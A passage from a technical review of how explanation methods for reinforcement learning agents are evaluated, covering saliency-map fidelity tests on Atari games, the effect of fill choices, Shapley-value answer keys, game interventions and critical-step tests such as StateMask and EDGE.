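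Studies also disagree somewhat about gradient methods. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, works much like an edge detector. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, reject this for game-playing agents. They compared six gradient-based methods on Breakout and Seaquest and preferred Guided Backpropagation, whose maps looked different for better-trained agents. The maps also led them to two programming errors in a network that was already scoring well. These results are decent evidence that the maps contain information about the network, but Rosynski and colleagues judged the maps by eye. Randomising the agents' weights would test Adebayo's finding more directly.

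### The insertion curve

To measure fidelity, Huber and colleagues started with a completely hidden screen and uncovered it in steps of 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the image, in the order given by the saliency map. At each step they recorded the agent's output for the action it had originally chosen. If the map is right, the output should recover quickly, which makes the area under the curve large. (A deletion curve starts with the full screen and hides the most important pixels first. Huber and colleagues left it out because it is too similar to the way these methods make their maps.)

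They computed four versions of the score, one for each combination of output (Q-value or advantage) and fill (black or random pixels). They divided each Q-value by its value on the full screen, because in Pac-Man some states had Q-values around 1 and others around 50. They left the advantage as it was. In both cases they chose the option that made the scores vary least between states.

The table gives the best of the seven variants in each test, averaged over 1,000 states, with the score of random maps in brackets.

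| Game | Q-value, black fill | Advantage, black fill | Q-value, random fill | Advantage, random fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Noise 0.38 (0.40) |
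| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

Random maps beat every method on advantage with random fill in Frostbite and Space Invaders. The margins are tiny compared with the variation between states (0.40 ± 1.2 against 0.38 ± 1.2 in Frostbite), so no method appears to have done noticeably better than chance.

The full results are more worrying than these two cases. Seven variants, four games and two outputs give 56 comparisons with random maps for each fill. Random maps score better in 35 of the 56 when the fill is random, but in only 2 when it is black. A researcher who tested only with black would have concluded that nearly all of these methods work.

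### How the fill changes the ranking

Spearman's rank correlation, used above for XRL-Bench, shows how far the versions of the test agree on the order of the seven variants:

| Game | Q-value: black and random fill | Advantage: black and random fill | Black fill: Q-value and advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | −0.79 | −0.93 | 0.36 |
| Breakout | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Frostbite | −0.68 | −0.61 | 0.45 |
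| Space Invaders | −0.71 | 0.33 | −0.04 |

The comparison covers only seven variants, three of which are versions of LIME, and many gaps under random fill are small. Even so, most values in the first two columns are strongly negative, whereas they would be close to 1 if the fill were a minor technical detail.

The likely reason is that a method does best when it alters pixels in the same way as the test. Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA had both used black in the main comparison. Huber and colleagues reran Occlusion Sensitivity with grey patches and left everything else unchanged. Its scores for the Q-value were:

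| Game | Black patches, black test | Grey patches, black test | Black patches, random test | Grey patches, random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 2.98 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.99 | −0.72 | −0.83 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 3.54 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.48 | −0.70 | 0.07 |

Except on the random test in Breakout, each colour scores best on the test that suits it. Grey probably suits the random test because random pixels are grey on average. SARFA follows the same pattern, so blurring is not a neutral choice. When SARFA used blur instead of black in Pac-Man, its advantage score fell from 1.70 to 0.23 on the black test and rose from −0.74 to 1.12 on the random test.

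A map made with black patches shows which pixels matter to the agent when those pixels turn black. The black insertion test measures almost the same thing, so a high score partly measures agreement between two similar procedures.

Rankings also depend on whether the score uses the Q-value or the advantage, but with better reason, since the two measure different things. With black fill, SARFA ranks first or second on the advantage in every game, but sixth or seventh on the Q-value. Including the reruns with grey and blur, SARFA has the best advantage score in five of eight tests, and Occlusion Sensitivity has the best Q-value score in five of eight. Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for explaining the choice of action, and Occlusion Sensitivity or RISE for explaining how the agent rates its situation. The advice about SARFA is better supported, since SARFA's formula removes anything that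 changes all Q-values equally. Occlusion Sensitivity's lead is less secure, because all three versions of LIME beat it on the Q-value in both Breakout and Space Invaders with black fill.

In image classification, too, the ranking depends on what replaces the removed pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested four saliency methods and a simple edge detector on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They removed pixels and measured the fall in the network's confidence. Gradient × input came first when they replaced pixels with the average colour, and SHAP came first when they used random colours. The order of removal mattered even more. Removing the least important pixels first gave the opposite ranking to removing the most important first, and put the edge detector near the top, although it uses no information about the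 network.

Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether a score ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. The scores were this inconsistent on single images, but their averages over 10,000 images were stable. Stable averages don't help much, though, if the ranking based on them reverses when the tester changes the order of removal. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network, and they present their results as evidence that such scores can fail, not as an estimate of how often they do.

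### Screens the agent has never seen

All these reversals share an underlying problem, which is that altering the input creates screens the game never produces, such as a Pac-Man maze that is half black or full of coloured static. The agent never saw such screens in training, so nothing it learned was shaped by them. If the Q-value drops sharply, the hidden pixels may have been important, or the agent may be reacting to an unfamiliar image.

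The Atari test may reward a map for finding the pixels that make the agent overestimate its reward the most. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by its value on the full screen, so every Q-value curve ends at 1. A perfect map would raise the curve to 1 immediately and keep it there, for an area of about 1. (The size of the published numbers suggests that the area is the average height of the curve.) Yet Occlusion Sensitivity scored 5.65 in Frostbite. On average, the agent expected more than five times as much reward from a partly blacked-out screen as from the real one, though a few states with Q-values near zero may have inflated the figure. Huber and colleagues also mention that their agents sometimes rated a completely hidden screen above the original. The test counts these overestimates in the map's favour because a larger area is better.

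Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, object that an agent has no reason to read a placeholder as missing information unless training has taught it what the placeholder means. In their example, two self-driving cars reach a junction where a sign shows a direction and a distance. Both turn right when they can read the whole sign. With the direction covered, one car chooses at random, while the other still turns right because it recognises the distance. The correct explanations differ even though the cars behave identically on complete signs. The direction deserves all the credit for the first car's turn, while the direction and distance share it equally for the second's. Any explanation of this kind therefore depends on an assumption about what the agent would do with less information, and painting pixels black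 is one way of making that assumption.

### Tuning a method to its score

Researchers often adjust a method's settings, such as the size of the patches, until its maps look reasonable, which favours plausible maps. Huber and colleagues instead searched for the settings that gave the best insertion scores. They tried 4,918 combinations on 10 game states and, for each method, kept the best one that took no more than three seconds per map.

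The study searched for each method's settings using only 10 Pac-Man states. To choose them, it ranked 28 settings of Occlusion Sensitivity on all 1,000 states, then looked for a set of 10 that gave nearly the same ranking. The best set's ranking correlated with the full one at 0.96 for the advantage and 0.95 for the Q-value. The study didn't show that the same states work as well for LIME or RISE, which have many more settings. The search covered 10 settings for Noise Sensitivity, 40 for Occlusion Sensitivity and more than 2,000 for RISE. With thousands of attempts on 10 states, some settings will do well by luck.

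The time limit lowered some methods' scores much more than others'. With a radius of one pixel, SARFA reached a combined tuning score of 7.03, but it needed 12 seconds per map. The setting that met the limit scored 1.46. RISE's score dropped much less, from 3.21 to 2.66. The final ranking therefore applies to people who want a map within three seconds, and the order might be different for those who can wait longer.

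The larger problem is that Huber and colleagues tuned the methods on the same kind of score that they then used to compare them. This treats every method equally and is better than tuning by eye. But if inflated Q-values raise the score, tuning selects the settings that produce them. Choosing settings with one fill and testing with another would have shown how much of the improvement carries over. The reruns with grey and blur suggest that little of it would.

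### Comparisons that don't use an alteration score

Other comparisons of saliency maps for agents avoid the fill problem, mostly because they don't measure fidelity. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compares two gradient-based methods with occlusion on simulated robot arms and prefers occlusion, but calls this judgement subjective. Rosynski and colleagues also judged the maps by eye and preferred a gradient method. The two studies used different agents and methods, so their preferences don't strictly conflict, but they don't provide a basis for ranking the methods.

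Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) took a more promising approach in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up each map's scores over whole objects, such as the ball or the paddle, and asked whether different methods led to the same conclusion about an agent. Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs. They repeated the key analyses with two gradient methods and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.

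The four methods agreed on the broad conclusions but differed on the details. In Breakout, all four showed that DQN agents concentrate on the bricks. In a version of Pong with two balls, with 50 agents for each set of rules, all four agreed on which ball the agents favoured. However, three of the methods gave more than 60% of their total score to the background, while LRP gave more to the objects. Beylier and colleagues take this as support for LRP, but it only shows that LRP maps look more sensible, because an agent might really be using something in the background.

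These results suggest that saliency maps are safer for comparing agents than for explaining a single frame. If two groups of agents see the same screens, a method's bias towards large or bright objects affects both groups and partly cancels out. Methods that agree could still share a bias, so Beylier and colleagues also checked some of their conclusions against the agents' behaviour.

### Tests that keep the input realistic

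Researchers outside reinforcement learning have proposed several partial fixes. The oldest, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the pixels that a method marks as important from the training images, trains a new network on the damaged images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Holes no longer confuse the new network because it was trained on them, but it can learn from their shape. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that the outline of the deleted area may reveal the class of the image, so accuracy stays high even though the useful pixels are gone. In Pong, a hole that always covered the ball would show the agent where the ball was. A later method, ROAD, fills the holes with noisy blends of the surrounding pixels, which makes their outline hard to detect and removes the need to retrain.

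Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, keep some training but separate it from the explanations. They fine-tune the network once on images with random parts removed, then test every method on that network, never removing a larger share of the image than was removed during fine-tuning. To check the score, they degraded an explanation method's output by increasing amounts, which gave them a known correct ranking. On images, text and time series, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier scores did. The ordinary score sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the known answer, much as in the Atari results.

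F-Fidelity addresses both the strange inputs and the information leaked by the shape of the holes, but it tests a fine-tuned copy of the model instead of the original. This could be a serious problem for an agent, because a copy that has learned to handle holes may rely on different parts of the screen. A tester would at least have to confirm that the copy still chooses the same actions as the original on complete screens.

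In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) alter the image without changing the network. An image generator repaints the region marked as important to match the network's second choice of class, and the test counts a success only if the network switches to that class. This excludes cases in which the network labels a blacked-out photograph a "jigsaw puzzle". On VGG, a standard network, the average gap between real and random maps was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for deleting pixels and 0.10 for filling them with the average colour. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, repainting did no better than blurring.

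Cohen and colleagues also report that people preferred the maps their score ranked highest, but this is evidence that the maps are plausible, and only weak evidence that they are faithful. The idea would be hard to apply to Atari. The generator would have to capture how the game works, keep several consecutive frames consistent, and produce a scene that calls for going right instead of left. It could easily produce a convincing image of an impossible situation, such as a Breakout screen with two balls.

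Beechey and colleagues offer a solution designed for reinforcement learning. They replace the hidden features with values from states that the agent actually visits. If C is the set of visible features, the probability of action a becomes

μ(a) = the sum over states s′ of p(s′ | C) × π(s′, a)

where p(s′ | C) is how often the agent is in state s′ when the visible features have their current values, and π(s′, a) is how often it then chooses a. Suppose a tester hides the pole's angle, and the agent pushes right in 80% of the visited states that match the other three numbers. The probability of pushing right is then 0.8. The agent never receives an impossible state, and nobody has to choose a colour.

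This solves the realism problem in principle, but Beechey and colleagues point out that a feature the agent never uses can then receive credit if it is correlated with one it does use. For the cart agent that reacts only to the rate at which the pole tips, the angle would get some of the credit, an error that a fidelity test ought to catch. Drawing the hidden values without regard to the visible ones avoids this error but brings back impossible states. For a screen with thousands of pixels, Beechey and colleagues would also need to estimate p(s′ | C), because the agent will rarely have visited another state with exactly the same visible pixels.

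With a simulator, a researcher can also change the game itself and have it draw a valid screen, as Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) did in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*.

Even with these fixes, researchers still have to choose between Q-value and advantage, and can still tune a method to the test. The fixes also don't guarantee consistent rankings. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, finds that insertion, deletion, ROAR and ROAD usually rank methods differently.

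Practice has changed slowly. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (November 2026) still fills removed pixels with the dataset's average colour. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (November 2026) regenerates the missing content and also deletes an equal amount at random for comparison. Random deletion is much easier to copy than regeneration, and XRL-Bench could add it without training anything new.

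## Is there a correct explanation to check against?

Even when inputs are hidden realistically, an alteration test doesn't compare an explanation with the correct one, because nobody knows the correct one. Training adjusts a network's weights so that the agent collects more reward, but it doesn't record why the network prefers one action to another. Some other facts about an agent can be checked. The designer knows the reward function, anyone can record what the agent does next, and someone who plants a fault knows where it is. But these facts don't show which inputs led to a particular decision.

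Some researchers look for agreement between methods instead. *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (2023) cites the lack of ground truth as the reason for using three attribution methods that work on different principles. Agreement makes it less likely that a result comes from a quirk of one formula, but all three methods pass signals backwards through the same network, so they could easily share a mistake.

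### Two lamps

Besides the lack of an answer key, another problem is that it can be unclear how much each input mattered even when the agent's decision rule is known. Suppose an agent turns right if either of two lamps is on, and otherwise drives straight ahead. When both lamps are on, it turns right, but the rule doesn't specify how much each lamp mattered.

| Definition | Left lamp | Right lamp |
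|---|---|---|
| Switch off this lamp and see what changes | 0 | 0 |
| Start with both off and switch on only this lamp | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

When both lamps are on, switching one off doesn't change the agent's action, but when both are off, switching one on makes the agent turn. The Shapley value averages a lamp's effect over the two orders in which the lamps could come on. The left lamp changes the action if it comes on first but not if it comes on second, so its value is (1 + 0) / 2.

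We know the agent's complete rule, and all three answers are correct because they address different questions: whether a lamp was necessary, whether it was sufficient, and how to divide the credit for the turn. A benchmark that used one of them as its answer key would score the other two as incorrect.

Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA, which appeared in the previous comparisons, hide one thing at a time, so they would give both lamps a score of 0. An alteration test that hides only the top-ranked input would give the same result whether that input was a lamp or the colour of the road, since the agent turns right in either case. Such redundancy is not unusual. An Atari agent sees several successive frames at once, so most objects appear in its input more than once.

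### Labels from people

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), the chess study that Huber and colleagues criticised, checked explanations against expert opinion. It used 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200, about master level, marked the pieces that mattered for the move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA and two older methods then scored every piece by removing it from the board and measuring how the chess program's evaluations changed.

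Puri and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure agreement with the experts. The AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a piece the experts marked than to one they didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. SARFA scored 0.92 and beat both older methods, whose results the paper shows only as curves. The AUC was still 0.92 after Puri and colleagues removed a random unmarked piece from each puzzle.

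As Huber and colleagues objected, agreement with experts doesn't show how the program chose its move. The same answer key would apply to two programs that chose the same move for different reasons. The program, Stockfish 10, also didn't learn by trial and error. It searches ahead through possible moves and rates positions by heuristics. Puri and colleagues do show a few maps for programs that learned by trial and error.

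Expert labels are probably closer to the truth for chess puzzles than they would be for an agent that plays Pac-Man badly, because a puzzle has one correct move and a program as strong as Stockfish has to react to the pieces that make it work. Still, if two pieces guard the same square, removing either one may change nothing. SARFA would then give both a score near 0, while an expert would probably mark at least one of them. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that scoring pieces separately can produce incorrect maps and that SARFA can't mark an empty square, though an open line is sometimes the main reason for a move.

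They also gave 15 puzzles to 40 club players, with or without a map:

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues' method | Iyer and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 78 s | 67 s | 71 s | 102 s |

The text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, but the table shows that players did far worse with them than with no map. The experiment suggests that a SARFA map is a good hint and that a bad map is worse than none. It doesn't test whether the players understood Stockfish, because they only had to find the best move.

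Human labels can also mislead when people use them to improve a model. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs. They planted shortcuts in the training images, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the right answer. Training methods that rewarded the model when its heat map fell on the clothing moved up to 14 percentage points more of the map's weight there. But when the shortcut no longer matched the answer, these methods raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, while changing the training images raised it by up to 4.8. The maps therefore looked much more sensible, although the models still relied heavily on the shortcut.

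Eye movements are another kind of human label. Beylier and colleagues mention a 2021 study in which saliency maps of Atari agents became more like human gaze as the agents improved. Treating this resemblance as evidence that the maps are right has the same weakness as relying on the chess labels.

### Agents and environments with a built-in answer

A tester who writes the agent's rule knows which inputs it uses and can check explanations against it. Suppose a program balancing a pole on a cart pushes the cart right whenever the pole is tipping right, and ignores the other three inputs. An explanation that attributes a push to the cart's position is wrong. This kind of test would be easy to add to XRL-Bench, but no published comparison of explanation methods for reinforcement learning seems to have used it.

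A hand-written rule has two drawbacks as a test. It determines which inputs matter but, as in the lamp example, not how much each one matters. It also behaves differently from a neural network. The program's output jumps from left to right at a tipping rate of zero and is constant everywhere else, so a gradient method that might work well on a network would find no influence in almost every state.

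Decision trees can express more complicated rules. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) used trees as explanations in a user study, and kept only policies whose trees chose the same action as the policy in at least 99% of held-out states. That is accurate enough to test whether people can predict an agent's actions, but not to identify its reasons, because a tree could copy nearly every push by using the pole's angle while the agent uses how fast the pole is tipping. This problem doesn't arise if the tree itself is the agent.

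Another option is to add an input unrelated to the task, such as a new random number at every step, and see whether an explanation gives it credit. However, this input may still affect the agent. When *MDP Playground* (2019), a collection of adjustable toy environments, added irrelevant dimensions to a task with two relevant ones, agents performed worse. The trained network may have learned to react to the noise, in which case an explanation that gives the noise credit is correct.

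The tester can check whether the random number affects the agent's output by changing only that number and watching the output. The agent could have met any of these values in training, so this check doesn't create strange inputs. If the output never changes, any credit an explanation gives the random number is an error under all three definitions in the lamp example. This is about as close to a clean test as the field can get, but it only catches false credit, so a method that gave every input a score of zero would pass.

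To test whether an explanation leaves out something the agent uses, the tester has to plant a feature that the agent does use. Dembinsky and colleagues checked what their classifiers used by comparing their accuracy on images containing only the clothing with their accuracy on images containing only the shortcut. A similar test for agents could put a light in the corner of the screen that usually indicates the best action. The tester would have to confirm that the agent follows the light before penalizing a map that omits it.

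In some environments the designers also know the best policy. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate a random neural network and declare its output to be the best action in every state. States and actions are lists of numbers, normally between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on how close the agent comes:

closeness = 1 − the average distance between the agent's numbers and the best ones

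reward = max(0, 4 × (closeness − 0.75))

An agent that always chooses 0.5 has an average closeness of 0.75, so the reward is positive only when closeness is above that. If the best action is (0.6, 0.2) and the agent chooses (0.7, 0.3), the closeness is 0.9 and the reward is 0.6.

Pleiss and colleagues designed these environments to test learning algorithms. They are excellent for that purpose because the tester can measure exactly how far an agent falls short in any state, but they don't show how the agent chooses its actions. Pleiss and colleagues trained agents with three standard algorithms and then tested them on states outside the training range. Closeness fell by an average of 1.4% just outside the range and by 5.1% in the outermost band tested. An agent that had learned the generating rule would have lost nothing, so these agents had learned approximations, which worked best within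 the training range. An explanation of the best policy could therefore be false of any of them.

A tester could avoid this problem by explaining the best policy instead of a trained agent. In the simplest setting, each number in the best action is a weighted sum of the inputs, squeezed to between 0 and 1, so the weights show how strongly each input affects that number. At higher settings, the best policy is a network with many layers, which is as hard to interpret as any agent.

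### Shapley values as the reference

A different approach is to decide what properties a correct explanation must have and derive the answer from them. Beechey and colleagues do this for reinforcement learning with the formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the n features of a state. If v(C) is the agent's output when it knows only the features in the set C, then the credit for feature i is

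φ(i) = the sum over all sets C without i of [|C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C and i) − v(C)]

The left lamp has two such sets, the empty set and the set containing only the right lamp. Each has weight ½, so the left lamp's credit is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
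- Symmetry: features that always contribute equally get equal credit.
- Nullity: a feature that never changes the output gets none.
- Linearity: the credits for a mixture of two policies are the same mixture of their separate credits.

In the lamp example, the efficiency and symmetry axioms are enough to determine the credits. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that we should accept the axioms. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to 1, and someone who wants to know whether the left lamp was necessary has no reason to insist on that.

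The formula also doesn't specify v, which Beechey and colleagues define in three ways. For behaviour, v(C) is the probability of an action, averaged over the visited states that match the known features. For outcomes, which their earlier paper called performance, it is the reward the agent would go on to collect if it saw only the features in C whenever it was in this state, and all features in every other state. For predictions, it is an estimate of future reward, averaged over the matching states.

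Their example of a self-driving car reading a road sign, now with a second junction, shows how far apart the three can be. Every move costs one point and arriving earns ten. At the first junction both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, while a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. The table shows the credit for the direction on the sign. (The distance gets the same credit in each case.)

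| Sign | Behaviour: the turn taken | Outcome: reward collected | Prediction: reward estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction: right, 10 miles | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction: left, 2 miles | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the arrow makes the car more likely to turn right. This doesn't affect the reward, since the other route is just as good. The arrow lowers the estimate of future reward from 8.5 to 8, because a right arrow appears only when the car is far from its destination. The correct credit for the arrow is therefore positive when explaining the car's action, zero when explaining the reward, and negative when explaining the estimate of future reward.

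Many earlier papers applied Shapley values to an agent's value estimates. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the earlier paper by the same group, argues that the results are not meaningfully related to the agent's behaviour or performance. In the later paper's noughts-and-crosses example, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected reward is zero in every position. Every square therefore gets zero credit for the prediction, even when the agent must block a line immediately to avoid losing. The outcome version gives the most credit to the two opposing marks that the agent has to block.

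### What an absent feature means

To compute v(C), somebody also has to decide how the agent would act without the other features. Suppose a new agent looks only at the left lamp, and both lamps run off one switch, so they are always on together or off together, half the time each. With both lamps on, there are two common ways to calculate the credit for turning right:

| Replace an unknown lamp with | Left lamp | Right lamp |
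|---|---|---|
| Values from visited states that match the known lamp (conditional) | ¼ | ¼ |
| Values from any visited state (marginal) | ½ | 0 |

Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version because the marginal one relies on impossible states, here one lamp on and the other off. They also argue that a trained network rarely ignores an input completely. These are reasonable objections, but a developer about to rewire the lamps needs to know that the agent ignores the right-hand one, and only the marginal version shows this. Using the conditional version as the answer key would penalise a method for correctly reporting it.

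*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes a third view, in which a change to one feature should carry over to the features that depend on it. Suppose the left lamp powers the right one. Switching off the left lamp then puts out both, so the original agent, which turns if either lamp is lit, no longer turns. Removal now gives the left lamp a score of 1 and the right lamp 0, although the agent is the same and both lamps scored 0 before.

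Computing exact values is also infeasible for most agents, because the number of sets doubles with every feature. Beechey and colleagues computed them for a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares, or 65,536 sets, and describe this as close to the feasible limit. The 520 inputs of Dunk City Dynasty would require more than 10^156 sets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to estimate the values for many states at once. This makes the framework more practical, but a benchmark that used the estimates would check one approximation against another.

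Shapley values are most useful as a reference for methods designed to compute them, such as DeepSHAP and TabularSHAP. A large error means the method has failed, provided the method and the reference use the same characteristic function v. SARFA is designed for a different purpose, so a mismatch with Shapley values would not show that it had failed.

### When two answer keys disagree

Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, tested Shapley values against another candidate for the correct explanation. (This is Felix Huber, not the Huber of the Atari comparison.) They trained an agent to play Connect Four with the colours of up to half of the pieces hidden, so that it learned to play with missing information. They collected 500 positions in which the agent gave a winning move a probability of at least 90%. They took the correct explanation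 to be the three pieces that the move completes into a line of four.

Estimated Shapley values generally put at least two of the three pieces in their top three in 75% or more of the positions. DeepSHAP, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and plain gradients did much better, despite weaker theoretical support. Wäldchen and colleagues suspect that the agent's behaviour partly explains the gap. When most of the colours were hidden, there was often no clear best move and the agents' output became almost random, which distorts any average over such cases.

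The winning line may also be an incomplete explanation. Another method searched for a small set of pieces that would keep the agent's output the same, and it often found pieces that suggested the right move for a different reason. Wäldchen and colleagues count these as errors, and some probably are. But a move can complete one line and block another, so the agent may have two sufficient reasons for it, like the agent with two lamps.

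They also ran a tournament in which each method chose half of the colours to reveal and the agent played using only that information. DeepSHAP and Guided Backpropagation again did well, level with the method that searched for small sets. Plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which had done well at finding the winning line, were in a weaker group. Revealing useful information is related to identifying the winning line, but the tournament can't replace checking explanations against that line.

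### Changing the game

Atrey and colleagues tested the conclusions that people draw from saliency maps, without comparing the maps to a correct one. They first reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 used them as evidence about an agent, making 46 claims. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence. For one of these, the maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so the researchers who made the claim put an extra pellet beside a familiar route, and the agent left it uneaten. Other claims are hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

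Atrey and colleagues then distinguish three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept in question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the wall of bricks |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new place |

A fat-hand intervention changes more than the experimenter intended. Saliency methods mostly use distortions, whereas Atrey and colleagues changed the game itself using Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games with editable states.

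The first case is a famous claim about Breakout, that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The maps seem to support this because they highlight the tunnel. If the agent recognises tunnels, the highlight should move with the bricks when they are shifted sideways. Instead, it became fainter when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the pattern.

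This result counts against the inference that the agent recognises tunnels in general, but it doesn't show that the map was wrong. If the agent had only ever tunnelled on one side, it might react only to the pixels there, and an accurate map would then look like this one. Atrey and colleagues also measured the map's brightness and didn't test where the agent sent the ball.

The other two cases come from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Viewers had the impression that enemies lit up when they came close, which would suggest that the agent watches for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, the method that hides whole objects showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its brightness. For the blurring method, the main text reports no correlation, but the appendix shows correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies, meaning that closer enemies were somewhat brighter.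 These correlations would have supported the viewers' impression, but they mostly disappeared when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves. A statistically significant relation remained for only one of the five, at −0.13. Some of these samples were small, so the tests could have missed a weak effect.

The displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. One hypothesis was that the agent uses the score to guide its route through the maze. Atrey and colleagues tested this by resetting the score at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. Each change altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score stayed close to the original. For the object-hiding method, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. All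 but one of these correlations are described as insignificant in the text, but three of the four are marked as significant in the appendix. This discrepancy hardly matters, because even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

The map's surprising result was correct. The agent played differently when only the score changed, so the score does affect it. But the brightness of the score on the map doesn't show how the agent uses it, or how badly the agent would play without a normal score. The experiment doesn't settle how the agent uses the score either, because a score that falls or starts at 3,000 never occurs in a normal game, and the agent may have reacted badly just because it had never seen one.

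## How are explanations of whole episodes and policies scored?

Atrey and colleagues modified the game to learn what an agent reacts to at a given moment. Some explanations instead cover a whole episode or policy, for example by identifying the few moves that decided a match or by approximating the policy with a small decision tree. Researchers score these explanations with different tests, which have their own weaknesses.

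### Random actions at critical moments

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines a critical step as one where a random action would change the final reward a lot. The paper's example is Pong, where an agent that has just hit the ball can move at random for a while without harm because the ball is flying away, but random moves just before the ball returns lose the point.

The test follows directly from the definition. The tester replays a recorded episode up to the steps that the explanation marks as critical, makes the agent act at random there, lets it finish the game by its own policy, and compares the final reward with the original. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, turned the result into a fidelity score, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, write as

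fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

Here d is the change in reward, d_max the largest possible change, l the number of steps with random actions, and L the length of the episode. A higher score is better. Guo and colleagues had used the same formula with the opposite sign, so lower is better in their charts.

The score measures damage per step. In an invented episode of 200 steps, with a largest possible change of 100 points, three explanations might do as follows (with natural logarithms):

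| Steps with random actions | Reward lost | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | log(0.05 / 0.005) = 2.30 |
| 10 | 30 | log(0.30 / 0.05) = 1.79 |
| 40 | 60 | log(0.60 / 0.20) = 1.10 |

The first explanation gets the better score, although its single step hardly affected the result. The test also covers only one unbroken run of steps per episode, so it leaves out most of an explanation that names ten separate moments. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation.

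Random actions have one clear advantage over blacked-out pixels because the simulator computes what happens next, so every state is a possible one. But the test shows only that the choice of action mattered at that point, not why the agent made that choice.

### Which methods find the critical moments?

EDGE trains a model to predict the final reward from recorded episodes and takes each step's importance from the model's weights. In the basic version, each weight is tied to a step number, so step 50 gets the same importance in every episode. This makes sense only if episodes unfold in similar ways.

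StateMask trains a second network, the mask, which decides at each step whether the agent acts normally or at random. The mask learns to randomise many steps without changing the expected reward, and the steps it does not randomise are the critical ones. In ten games, the masked agent's expected reward differed from the original by 5.2% on average and 15.0% at most.

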